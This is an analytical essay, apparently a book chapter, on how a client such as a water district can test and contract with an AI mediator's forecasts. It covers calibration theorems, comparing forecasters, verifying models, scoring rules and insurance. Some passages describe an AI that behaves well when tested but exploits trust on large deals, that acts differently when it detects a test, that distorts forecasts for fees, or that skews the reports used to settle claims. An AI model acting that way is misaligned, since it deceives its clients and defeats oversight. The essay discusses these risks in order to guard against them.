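Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in "Asymptotic Calibration" (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be sure of becoming calibrated, whatever the weather does. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), they first circulated the result in 1991, and many journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

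Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a simple way to do it. The forecaster uses only round numbers (0%, 10%, ..., 100%). For each one it keeps a running *gap*, the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number there should have been. Suppose it has said 30% on 20 days and 8 of them were rainy. There should have been 6, so the gap is +2. It has also said 40% on 20 days, of which 7 were rainy instead of 8, so that gap is −1.

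For tomorrow, the forecaster picks between these two numbers at random, saying 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. If it rains, a forecast of 30% widens the first gap and a forecast of 40% narrows the second. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. The forecaster chooses the two probabilities so that

p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ = 0,

where G₁ and G₂ are the gaps. Here that is 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. The good and bad effects then nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains.

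The forecaster can always find such a pair unless some gap is exactly zero, in which case the forecaster uses the percentage with that gap. The gap at 0% cannot be negative, because it cannot rain on fewer than zero days, and the gap at 100% cannot be positive. So if no gap is zero, a positive gap must sit next to a negative one somewhere on the scale. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it repairs the past record without predicting anything.

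The random choice is essential. If the forecaster's next number were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%, and every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. With the random choice, the guarantee holds even against such an opponent, as long as the opponent can't foresee the draw.

The method also takes time. Hart shows that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration score to 1/N. That is 1,000 forecasts for an average error of 10 percentage points and 8,000 for an error of 5. An AI system that answers thousands of short-term questions could easily build a record that long.

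### The general result

A better test might seem to be the answer. To see why it is hard to find one, let s be the full sequence of outcomes and P the forecaster's *theory*, a rule that gives a probability after every possible history. A test T takes both and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A forecaster who knows the truth should nearly always pass, so for every theory P,

P{s : T(s, P) = 1} ≥ 1 − ε.

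In words, if the outcomes really follow P, then P passes with probability at least 1 − ε. An ignorant forecaster instead picks a theory at random, using some random device ζ. It can fool the test if, for every sequence s,

ζ{P : T(s, P) = 1} ≥ 1 − ε − δ,

where δ is as small as one likes. This means that whatever happens, the theory it picked will probably pass.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a test with the first property can be fooled in this way. In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski, Sandroni and Eran Shmaya extended his result to all the usual tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni note that many standard statistical tests, including calibration tests, are of this kind.

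The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew how nature chose the outcomes could pass the test by announcing that rule. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in such a game can do just as well with a single random strategy, chosen without knowing what the opponent will do. So some random strategy must pass nearly as often as the true rule would, however nature chooses the outcomes.

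A strategic forecaster will therefore pass such a test whatever the data turn out to be. A pass is not evidence of knowledge, and a penalty for failing will not deter an ignorant forecaster from posing as an expert. But the theorem applies only when the forecaster knows the test in advance and the tester is unwilling to rule out any pattern of outcomes.

### Ways to make the test harder to fool

The simplest way to get around the theorem is to rule out some patterns. If the district is confident that severe droughts come independently and at a fixed rate, it can require the forecaster to name one rate and keep to it. An ignorant forecaster then can't make up for past errors by changing the rate, and a long enough record will expose a bad guess. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2008 that a test can be impossible to manipulate when the tester suitably limits the permitted theories. The drawback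 is that an honest expert who knows the climate is changing may fail the test, because the permitted theories don't include the true one.

Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 test permits any theory but requires the forecaster to hand over the whole theory before the data arrive, including what it would predict after events that never happen. In a simplified version, the tester lists possible sequences of outcomes, such as "a severe drought every year", and gives each a small allowance, with the allowances totaling less than 1%. The forecaster fails if the outcomes follow a listed sequence from the start for so long that the theory gave a match of that length a probability below the sequence's allowance.

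Suppose the allowance for the listed sequence with a severe drought every year is 0.1%. A theory that gives each year an independent 5% chance of severe drought puts the probability of two in a row at 0.25% and three in a row at about 0.01%, which is below the allowance. The theory therefore fails if the first three years all bring severe droughts and some later year does not. A forecaster with the true theory fails less than 1% of the time, because the allowances add up to less than 1%. However an ignorant forecaster picks a theory, some sequences of outcomes follow a listed one for long enough before departing from it that nearly every theory the forecaster might have picked fails.

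The weakness is that the river may be extremely unlikely to follow such a sequence. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that their test will probably catch an ignorant forecaster, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. They also report that no test can completely fix this weakness, because for any finite list of ways the river might behave, an ignorant forecaster can find a strategy that will probably pass under all of them.

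Still, demanding the whole theory is more practical with an AI system than with a person. The developer could freeze a copy of the mediator's model and let the district ask what the copy would forecast after any history. The copy could not then improve its record by adjusting later forecasts in ways the district could not have checked beforehand.

Another approach relies on limits to computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that an ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are too hard for any efficient program. Computational difficulty helps the tester here, whereas it helped the dishonest seller of derivatives in the model by Arora and colleagues. But Fortnow and Vohra's result relies on outcomes generated by a specially designed process, and there is no reason to expect a river to follow such a process.

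### Comparing two forecasters

Comparing two forecasters is often easier than judging whether one of them is good. The usual tool is the *likelihood ratio*, which the district calculates by multiplying together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, then dividing one forecaster's product by the other's.

Suppose the mediator puts the chance of a severe drought at 5% every year and a hydrologist puts it at 10%. Three severe droughts come in the next 20 years. Each drought doubles the odds in the hydrologist's favour, and each year without one multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.95. The likelihood ratio is

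2³ × (0.90 / 0.95)¹⁷ ≈ 3.2,

so the record favours the hydrologist by about three to one. With only one drought in 20 years, it would slightly favour the mediator.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a test in 2008 that names whichever forecaster is ahead on this measure. They proved that if one forecaster knows the true probabilities, either the test names that forecaster or the other's predictions are close to those probabilities. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) object that this test picks a winner even when the lead is tiny. Their version turns the ratio into shares of confidence, which here would be 76% for the hydrologist and 24% for the mediator. They show that it is essentially the only test that treats both forecasters alike and meets two other reasonable conditions.

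Kavaler and Smorodinsky also prove that, for any desired level of confidence, there is a fixed number of periods of clear disagreement after which the informed forecaster will very probably be ahead, whatever process produces the outcomes. However, they showed in *On comparison of expert* (2017) that some disagreements can never be settled with certainty. If two forecasters differ only about the first year and agree from then on, later data cannot distinguish between them.

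In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a different test, *cross-calibration*, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Across all the occasions when the mediator said 5% and the hydrologist said 10%, droughts cannot occur at both rates, so at most one of the two forecasters can pass in the long run. A forecaster who knows the truth will pass whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster can also pass alongside an informed one, but only if the process generating the outcomes belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense.

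These results are strongest when at least one forecaster is informed. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the likelihood ratio favours the first by about 135 to 1. The first forecaster is closer to the true 50%, but still wrong. Similarly, suppose the true chance of severe drought were 10%, a mediator said 5% and a second AI model said 6%. A comparison would favour the second model, but the district would still lose money if it signed on that model's advice.

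A forecaster can also do well in a comparison by taking another forecaster's predictions and correcting their calibration errors. Foster and Hart (2022) developed a method for this, which they call *calibeating*. If it rains 60% of the time after a public forecast of 70%, the second forecaster says 60% and gets a better Brier score without knowing anything about the weather. The corrected forecasts may be useful to clients, but a mediator that earned its record this way would have no predictions to correct when it had to forecast a private deal.

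### How long a record the district would need

For the water deal, the mediator forecasts an 85% chance of a normal year, 10% of a moderate drought and 5% of a severe one. The nearest forecast that would reverse the district's verdict is 81.5%, 11.1% and 7.4%, which marks the verdict's robustness margin. The likelihood ratio between the two forecasts shows how many years of evidence it would take to tell them apart.

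| What happens in a year | Odds for the reversing forecast are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Normal year | 0.959 |
| Moderate drought | 1.11 |
| Severe drought | 1.48 |

If the reversing forecast is correct, a century averages 81.5 normal years, 11.1 moderate droughts and 7.4 severe ones. Multiplying the factors for all these years gives about 1.9, so a century of records less than doubles the odds.

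The relative entropy between the forecasts gives the same answer more directly, because it is the average gain in the logarithm of the odds per year. It is about 0.006 nats. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so the district would need

3.0 / 0.006 ≈ 500 independent years.

Even then, the evidence would point towards the wrong forecast about one time in ten. The district's 75 years of reservoir records would typically shift the odds by a factor of only 1.6. Telling a 5% chance of severe drought from a 10% chance is easier, but reaching odds of 20 to 1 would still take roughly 140 to 180 years of records.

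The mediator could be tested on many rivers instead of one. Ten years of forecasts for 50 rivers would give 500 river-years, but rivers tend to run dry together, so these would provide much less evidence than 500 independent years. The pooled record would also test the mediator's general method and could miss an error about this particular river, such as a failure to notice a new dam upstream.

The calculation matters more for the district than the theorems about ignorant forecasters, which describe what a strategic forecaster could achieve with a long record of repeated forecasts. For rare events like severe droughts, the record is too short to tell an accurate forecast from a slightly wrong one, even if nobody is trying to cheat. For frequent events, such as late deliveries in a supply contract, a few hundred cases may accumulate in months, making the record much more informative.

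### An informed forecaster with something to gain

An AI mediator is likely to be well informed, given how well AI systems now forecast, and to benefit when people sign. A calibration test only partly protects against such a forecaster.

Suppose the mediator offers the water deal to 100 districts and earns a fee for each signature. Moderate droughts come in 10% of years everywhere, so each district gains if severe droughts come in fewer than 7.8% of years. The mediator knows that severe droughts come in 2% of years on half the rivers and 10% on the other half. If it tells the truth, 50 districts sign and together gain an average of $52 million a year.

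The mediator could instead tell all 100 districts that the chance is 6%. All of them would sign, and the mediator would be perfectly calibrated, because severe droughts would come in 6% of cases. But the 50 districts on the riskier rivers would together lose $20 million a year, which would cut the total gain to $32 million.

Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated expert can distort forecasts only by blending high and low probabilities into a vaguer forecast, which cannot change their average. The mediator could not tell every district that the chance of drought was 5%, for example, because droughts would occur more often than that. A client who trusts calibrated forecasts will also do at least as well as one who always signs or always refuses. Here the districts would have earned the same $32 million by signing without any forecast.

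At best, the expert does as well under this test as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does by choosing the investigation. Jain and Perchet show that a calibration test can replace the prosecutor's advance commitment if the penalty for failing is large enough. But they assume an unlimited number of forecasts, and an expert with a short record can misreport more and still pass.

For instance, suppose the mediator has forecast a 5% chance for each of 200 events. It was honest about 190 of them, but the true chance was 10% for the ten deals that would earn it the most. The client should then expect 10.5 events to happen instead of 10, while luck alone typically moves the count by about 3 in either direction. If the client knows where the mediator's interests lie, it could sensibly check those ten deals separately. But the expected count there is 1 instead of 0.5, so even this check would rarely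 reveal anything.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A record of forecasts also has gaps that waiting longer or using better statistics cannot always fill. If the district turns down a deal, it never learns what the deal would have paid. It can still observe whether a drought came, because the river is public. But if it rejects a contract with a supplier, nobody finds out whether that supplier would have delivered late. The record then covers only the deals that looked good enough to sign, which tend to include the ones the mediator overestimated.

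For small deals, the client can partly fix this by experimenting. Foster and Hart point out that when a forecast is close to the point where a decision changes, choosing at random does little harm and shows what each choice leads to. A company with hundreds of small contracts could choose at random which borderline ones to sign, then compare the results with the mediator's forecasts. A district cannot do this with a single ten-year water contract.

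Long contracts also resolve too slowly to test the model behind them. By the time the district can tell whether the forecast for a ten-year deal was sound, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. The district can ask for forecasts of outcomes it will learn sooner, such as next spring's reservoir level. But a model can be good at predicting next spring's level and still be wrong about how often severe droughts occur.

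A proposer that behaves well on small deals may not do so when much more is at stake. A dishonest human adviser can build trust on small deals and exploit it on a large one, and an AI system trained to maximize its operator's income could learn the same strategy. Researchers have found that current AI models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and that some behave differently when they detect a test. A clean record from a trial period is therefore weaker evidence about a large deal than a clean record over the same number of forecasts made under real conditions.

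### Checking a model instead of a record

The district could ask the mediator for its drought model and test it directly. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar problem, in which a client buys a model from a company with more data and computing power. The client (the *verifier*) wants to confirm that the model is good without repeating all the work, but the company (the *prover*) may lie.

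It would not be enough for the company to prove that it ran its training program as promised. Goldwasser and colleagues note that it might have used skewed data, and that a model can perform badly even after flawless training. They instead want a proof about the result. If L(h) is the share of cases that model h gets wrong, the verifier should accept it only if

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where L(H) is the lowest error rate that any model in an agreed class H can reach. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier with high probability. A dishonest one must almost always fail to pass off a worse model, even with unlimited computing power.

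Checking a model takes far fewer cases than learning one if the client knows that some model in the class is perfect. The client then only has to measure the error rate of the model it receives. Measuring that to within five percentage points, with 90% confidence, takes at most about 600 random cases, however complicated the model is. The number of cases needed to find a good model grows without limit as the class becomes more flexible.

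The problem is harder when no model is perfect. If a model is wrong in 15% of cases, the client can't tell from this figure whether other models in its class are much better, so the prover has to show that none are.

Suppose, for example, that each model predicts a water shortage whenever the winter snowpack is below some cutoff. The prover offers a cutoff of 50 cm, which is wrong in 20% of cases. It also points out that in 10% of cases the snow was below 40 cm but no shortage followed, and in another 10% the snow was above 60 cm but a shortage followed. Any cutoff of 40 cm or more gets the first group wrong, and any lower cutoff gets the second group wrong. So every cutoff is wrong in at least 10% of cases, and the error rate of the prover's cutoff is at most twice the lowest possible.

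The client needs only enough data to check these three percentages and doesn't have to try every cutoff. With a single cutoff, this saves little data because a good cutoff is easy to find anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models with many separate cutoffs, where it saves much more. A client working alone might need 10,000 cases to estimate the best possible error rate, but with the prover's help it would need roughly the square root of that, about 100, ignoring constant factors. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops more general tools and applies them to further classes of models.

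Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class of models for which checking a proposed model takes almost as much data as learning the best one. In a small sample, data that one model in the class fits perfectly look just like data that none of them fits, so a client with little data can't refute a dishonest prover who offers a bad model and claims that nothing better exists. Whether checking saves the client any data therefore depends on the kind of model.

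#### What the guarantee covers

Both error rates in the guarantee are averages over the source of the verifier's data. If the climate changes, or the contract depends on conditions the sample didn't include, the guarantee no longer applies. The definition in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) makes part of this explicit by specifying two sets of data sources, one for which an honest prover must succeed and one for which a dishonest prover must fail. A cautious client should want the second set to be as broad as possible, but even the broadest guarantee covers only the source the client sampled.

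Averaging also hides rare failures. If severe droughts come in 5% of years, a model that never predicts one is wrong about droughts only 5% of the time. With ε set at 5%, it could pass as nearly the best in its class, although it misses every event that would cost the district $16 million. The guarantee also applies to yes-or-no predictions, while the district needs probabilities. Even the checks that are efficient in theory may need hundreds of independent cases, which would take centuries to collect at one drought record a year.

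#### Two provers with opposing interests

The district may be able to check more if it has two provers that want opposite results. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a client who must choose the better of two models with the help of two powerful provers, one of which is honest. The client doesn't know which one, but it can make each prover check the other.

Suppose the mediator claims that its model makes 40,000 errors in an archive of a million past cases. The client asks it to split this total between the two halves of the archive, then asks the other prover which half's count is false. The client repeats this with the chosen half until, after about 20 rounds, only one case is left. The client then looks up the answer for that case to find out who lied. This lets the client pick a model almost as good as the better of the two by looking up only one answer,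 whereas with a single prover it would have to check nearly every case to do as well.

The most precise version may require an enormous amount of work from the provers. Canetti and colleagues also prove that the savings shrink if the client can only observe random cases instead of choosing which ones to look up. It then needs on the order of 100 cases to choose a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the better model's.

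The method's guarantee assumes that one prover is honest, though the researchers expect it to hold for two self-interested provers with opposing goals. AI agents for the district and the city might qualify as such provers, unless they run on models that share the same errors or hidden bias. The agents could use the method to settle which of two models better fits an archive of daily river readings. It would not show which model will be right about the next ten years, because those readings don't exist yet.

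## Contract terms that put forecast risk on the proposer

The district would need centuries of records to distinguish the mediator's forecast from one that would reverse the district's decision. It can instead ask for terms under which the mediator, or the company behind it, loses money if severe droughts are more common than forecast. A mediator that knows its 5% forecast is too low then has a reason to correct it, and the district gets some money back if the error was honest.

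Most of the theory concerns human experts who want to be paid. An AI system doesn't keep what it earns, so contract terms that put forecast risk on it work only if the money matters to the company that built or operates it, or if the developer trains the system on the same rewards.

### Paying for accuracy

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects the most by reporting the probabilities it believes. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. As Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out, a flat payment of $5 is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate. A common strictly proper rule is the quadratic one:

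score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities).

Suppose the mediator privately believes a severe drought has a 10% chance. If it reports 10%, the squares of the two probabilities add up to 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. It scores 0.2 − 0.82 = −0.62 if the drought comes and 1.8 − 0.82 = 0.98 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.1 × (−0.62) + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.82. The table compares this with two other reports.

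| Reported chance | Score after a drought | Score after no drought | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.805 | 0.995 | 0.815 |
| 10% (honest) | −0.62 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 20% | −0.28 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

An honest report earns the highest expected score, but with two outcomes a false one lowers it by only twice the square of the error, so small lies lose very little. Suppose the mediator earns $100,000 a year if the district signs. To make it unprofitable to report a 5% chance of drought instead of 10%, each point of score would have to be worth $20 million. An honest mediator's pay would then differ by $32 million between a year with a drought and a year without one.

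It is cheaper to remove the mediator's interest in the decision than to outweigh it. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, does this with a *compensation rule*, which pays the forecaster an ordinary score minus whatever it gains from the decision its forecast leads to. Here, the district would deduct $100,000 from the mediator's score payment whenever it signed, or arrange for the mediator to get $100,000 whether or not it signed. Even a small score then gives the mediator a reason to be honest.

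But the district has to know what the mediator gains. If the true figure is $120,000, the mediator still has a $20,000 interest, and each point must be worth at least $4 million to deter the same lie. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who only partly knows the expert's interests can't guarantee honest reports, but can limit how far the reports stray from the truth and how much harm they do. Even those limits would be hard to set for an AI system whose bias comes from its training.

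### When the forecast decides what anyone observes

The district can score a drought forecast whether or not it signs the deal. But when a company uses a forecast to choose between suppliers, it sees only the chosen supplier's results, so it can score only the forecast for that supplier.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert believes solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the figure for wind. She will be paid for improving the forecast, according to a quadratic score. If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn 2/9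 for her correction. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had identified the problem in "Decision Rules and Decision Markets" (2010). Suppose one supplier delivers on time half the time and another only a quarter of the time, and the forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the company picks the first supplier and the forecaster expects ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it claims that the first supplier is on time only 20% of the time, the company picks the second and the forecaster expects about −0.56. The forecaster does better with the worse supplier because that supplier's deliveries are easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent this when there is one forecaster and the company always picks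 the option that looks best.

#### Choosing at random

One solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen, even the one that looks worst. Chen and colleagues prove that a market of forecasters needs this for honest forecasting always to be the best strategy. The company divides each score by the probability it gave to the option it chose. If it picks the better-looking supplier 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, it multiplies any score for the second supplier by 20. The forecaster then expects the same score as if the company had tried both. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the rarely marked ones are worth more.

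This method sometimes requires the company to choose an option it believes is bad. That might be acceptable for one delivery of vegetables, but a district can't sign a ten-year water contract that it expects to lose money on to keep its forecaster honest. Making the bad choice rarer also makes the payments larger, since an option chosen 1% of the time needs scores a hundred times as big. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that would move the financial risk to a third party, but the district would still have signed the contract.

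#### Giving the forecaster a stake

A client that always follows the forecaster's recommendation can pay the forecaster with a share of the results. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from some edge cases, every payment rule that rewards the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the client's project.

For example, the district could offer the mediator shares that each pay 0.1% of the district's net payoff, at $10 for the first, $20 for the second and so on. If the mediator believes that the deal is worth $0.5 million a year, it will value each share at $500 a year and buy about 50. If it believes that severe droughts have a 10% chance, it will expect each share to lose $400 a year, so it will buy none and recommend refusing the deal. The district can expect to pay about $12,000 a year for an honest recommendation, through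 the mediator's profit on the 50 shares. With those shares, the mediator would owe the district $800,000 after a severe drought. The stake must still be large enough to outweigh any fee that the mediator earns if the deal is signed.

The district would learn the deal's expected value but not the probabilities behind it. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward the expert for revealing the recommended option's expected value, but nothing else about that option. Any extra reward for predicting particular outcomes would tempt the expert to recommend options with predictable results. The district can safely score drought forecasts separately, because the deal doesn't affect the weather. The district also has to measure its net payoff, which it can't observe directly.

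The size of the stake is also hard to set, because the client rarely knows what information the expert could gather or what it would cost. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, looks for the payment scheme that does least badly in the worst case.

#### Setting forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) avoids random choices and shares by using at least two forecasters. Each earns its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the company towards the more predictable supplier would raise everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains from it. Hudson proves that honest forecasts can then guide the company to its preferred option every time, and that this is possible only with this kind of zero-sum competition. In a toy simulation, training on this objective made the models more accurate and could remove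 manipulative habits they had already learned.

The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Two language models that made the same mistaken forecast about a supplier would both score zero, so the scoring would give neither an incentive to change it.

### Contracts that only an informed forecaster would accept

A client could also learn something from whether a forecaster accepts a contract, but it is hard to design one that experts would accept and ignorant forecasters would refuse. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2007 that if an expert is defined as someone who already knows the probabilities, any contract that every expert would accept is also safe for an ignorant forecaster. This follows from the same minimax theorem that explains why ignorant forecasters can pass calibration tests. Researchers have since found several ways around the result, each with its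 own conditions.

In 2011, Moshe Babaioff and colleagues showed that screening can work if the client can rule out enough possibilities. Suppose the district knows that severe droughts come in either 2% or 10% of years. It offers this contract for next year.

| Rate the forecaster names | Paid if a drought comes | Paid if none comes | Expected if the named rate is right | Expected at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
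| 2% | −$97,000 | +$3,000 | +$1,000 | −$3,000 |
| 10% | +$91,000 | −$9,000 | +$1,000 | −$3,000 |

A forecaster who knows the true drought rate expects to make $1,000. One who thinks the two rates equally likely puts the chance of a drought at 6%, and expects to lose $3,000 whichever rate it names. But few clients can honestly rule out rates in between. If 6% were a possible true rate, the contract would have to attract experts who knew that, and ignorant forecasters would then accept it too.

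*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines an expert as someone who can find out more, which suits an AI system that can run an analysis on request. In the paper's contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose a new irrigation method works on either 75% or 25% of farms, and a pilot study points to the right figure three times in four. The payment is $36,000, the penalty is $80,000 and the study costs $4,000. A forecaster who has no idea which figure is right and can't find out pays the penalty half the time and expects to lose $4,000. An expert who runs the study pays the penalty 3/8 of the time and expects to make $2,000 after the cost of the study.

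This works if the forecaster cares only about its average payoff and the client knows roughly how much the research costs and how much it helps. Even then, Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter uninformed forecasters under every belief they might hold. A mediator that is sure of a wrong figure will accept the contract, and AI forecasters are known to be overconfident.

Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, use a rival instead. Each expert earns the difference between its Brier score and the other's, signed so that the more accurate forecast wins money, plus a small bonus. An informed expert can't expect to lose. An uninformed one that judges by the worst case refuses, because the rival may know the truth. If the chance of drought is either 5% or 10%, its safest report is 7.5%, which trails an informed rival by 0.00125 points, so the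 bonus has to be smaller than that. (The bonus in the paper's own proof is twice as large as the argument allows.)

The contract fails when two uninformed experts give identical forecasts, because both are then sure of the bonus. Barreras and Riascos treat this as an exception, but it could be common among AI systems that learned from much of the same text.

A client can also offer a menu of contracts and see which one the forecaster picks. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies a regulator that offers drug companies and other applicants several combinations of an upfront cost, a test and a reward for passing. Confident applicants choose differently from doubtful ones. With the right menu, the regulator can do as well as if it knew their beliefs, at almost no extra cost. The applicants in the model care only about average profit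 and cannot tamper with the test.

The district could use this idea for the mediator's fee by offering a choice between a certain $60,000 and $90,000 if no severe drought comes in the next five years. If the mediator believes its own forecast of a 5% chance of drought each year, and that years are independent, it expects about $70,000 from the second option. If it believes the chance is 10%, it expects only $53,000 and should take the $60,000. The two options are equal at a yearly drought chance of about 7.8%, which is also where the district stops gaining from the deal. The district must pay the fee whether or not it signs, or the mediator will choose the risky option just to win the signature. A hidden gain of $7,000 from the signature would also be enough to make a mediator that believes 10% choose the risky option.

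### Asking the proposer to insure its forecast

If severe droughts really occur in 5% of years, $16 million of cover against them costs the seller an average of $0.8 million a year. The district can therefore ask the mediator's backer to sell it that cover for $0.8 million. The table shows the district's net payoffs in millions of dollars.

| | Without cover | With cover |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | +2 | +1.2 |
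| Moderate drought | −4 | −4.8 |
| Severe drought | −16 | −0.8 |
| Expected, if severe drought is 5% likely | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Expected, if severe drought is 10% likely | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The cover costs the district nothing on average if the forecast is right. If severe droughts are twice as likely as forecast, the backer loses $0.8 million a year and the district still gains. If the probability of moderate drought is 10%, the cover raises the district's break-even probability for severe drought from 7.8% to 30%, so the district no longer needs to know much about severe droughts.

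The district still depends on the forecast for moderate droughts and on its own estimate of the losses. If a severe drought kills the orchard trees and costs $28 million, it loses $12.8 million even with the cover. A policy that paid for actual losses would fix this, but the district would then have less reason to protect its trees and some reason to exaggerate the damage.

Insurance also deters lies with less money at stake than a scoring rule. A mediator that states a probability of 5% when it believes 10% expects to lose five cents a year on each dollar of cover it sells at the stated odds. With $2 million of cover, that loss cancels its $100,000 fee for the signature. The quadratic rule needed payments that varied by $32 million to do the same.

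#### What a refusal means

A backer may refuse to sell the cover for $0.8 million because it thinks the forecast is too low, or because it wants to be paid for taking a risk. Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul estimated in "Catastrophe Risk Pricing" (2008) that investors in catastrophe bonds, which lose their value after a disaster, had charged about 2.7 times the expected loss. At that rate, the cover would cost about $2.2 million a year, more than the $1.3 million the district can pay before the deal stops being worthwhile. A quote of $1.6 million could come from an insurer that puts the chance of a payout at 10% and charges nothing for risk, or from one that puts it at 5% and charges twice the expected loss.

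The district can partly separate the two explanations by asking for less cover. A large company has no reason to fear the risk of a $160,000 policy, so if it refuses to sell one for $8,000, it probably doesn't believe the 5% figure. But a mediator that earns $100,000 when the deal is signed could sell that policy at a loss and still make money overall. The most useful amount of cover is above $2 million but small compared with the backer's wealth.

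A quote from an outside insurer also provides a second forecast, made by a company that will lose money if the forecast is wrong. The quote is a weaker check if the insurer uses the mediator's drought model.

When the proposer is the city's agent, the city is the natural seller. Its expected payoff stays at +$0.1 million on the stated forecast, because the premium it collects equals the claims it expects to pay. The city would pay less in normal years and much more in severe droughts, which moves the contract towards payment on delivery. The city gains $24 million from the deal in a severe drought, but mostly by avoiding water shortages, so it would still have to find the cash to pay the claims.

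#### Who pays the claim

An AI system can't own assets or be sued, so a person or company has to accept liability for it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case concerned a company's statements to its own customer about its own prices. A developer whose model gives a stranger a poor drought forecast has more room to dispute liability, and its terms of service may leave little to recover. OpenAI's terms of use, for instance, have limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid over the previous year.

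The district therefore needs a signed promise to pay, and a backer with enough money to keep it. Economists who study pay-for-performance contracts often assume *limited liability*, meaning that the client can withhold payment but can't impose a fine. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption about companies that sell language-model output. The assumption is reasonable there, but in the district's contract, limited liability would let the mediator gain by understating the risk of drought. If the mediator forfeits its $100,000 fee after a severe drought and owes nothing more, it still expects to keep $90,000 on average when the true chance of such a drought is 10%.

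A backer that has accepted full liability may still be unable to pay when many claims come due at once. Suppose it sells the same cover to 100 districts and collects $80 million a year. If a regional drought hits half of them, it owes $800 million. If it paid only half of each claim, a district facing a 10% chance of severe drought would lose $0.4 million a year on average, the same as with no cover. The insurer AIG faced this problem in 2008 after selling protection on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-backed securities. When the securities lost value together, the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion to prevent its bankruptcy. A deposit held by a third party removes this risk, but the backer will charge for tying up the money.

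#### A proposer that can influence the result

A backer that has sold drought cover gains if the official record shows no drought. If its AI system also manages the reservoir or writes the report that decides claims, the district has given the backer a reason to distort the reservoir's management or the report.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, works out how much influence of this kind a payment scheme can tolerate. An adviser stays honest if

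γ > D + 2Lε,

where γ is what it expects to lose by misreporting when the evaluation is fair, D is its gain from the decision, L is the most that its payment can vary with the evaluation, and ε is how far its own report can shift the probability of any official finding. Suppose γ is 5% of L. If ε is 1%, honesty survives when 3% of L exceeds D, so an adviser with $100,000 at stake in the decision needs payments that can vary by more than $3.3 million. If ε is 3%, the last term is 6% of L, which is larger than γ however big the payments are.

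Larger payments can outweigh the proposer's interest in the decision, but they can't make up for the proposer's control over the evaluation. The district should have someone unconnected to the proposer read the reservoir gauge, and should write the rule for a "severe drought" into the contract before anyone sells cover. These checks cost money. In an example from Saig and colleagues, good work is worth 2 to the client and costs the provider 1, but verifying it costs another 1, which uses up the whole gain.

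### Terms that make the forecast matter less

If no credible backer will sell cover, the parties can rewrite the deal so that less depends on the forecast. Each way of doing this gives up some of the deal's gains.

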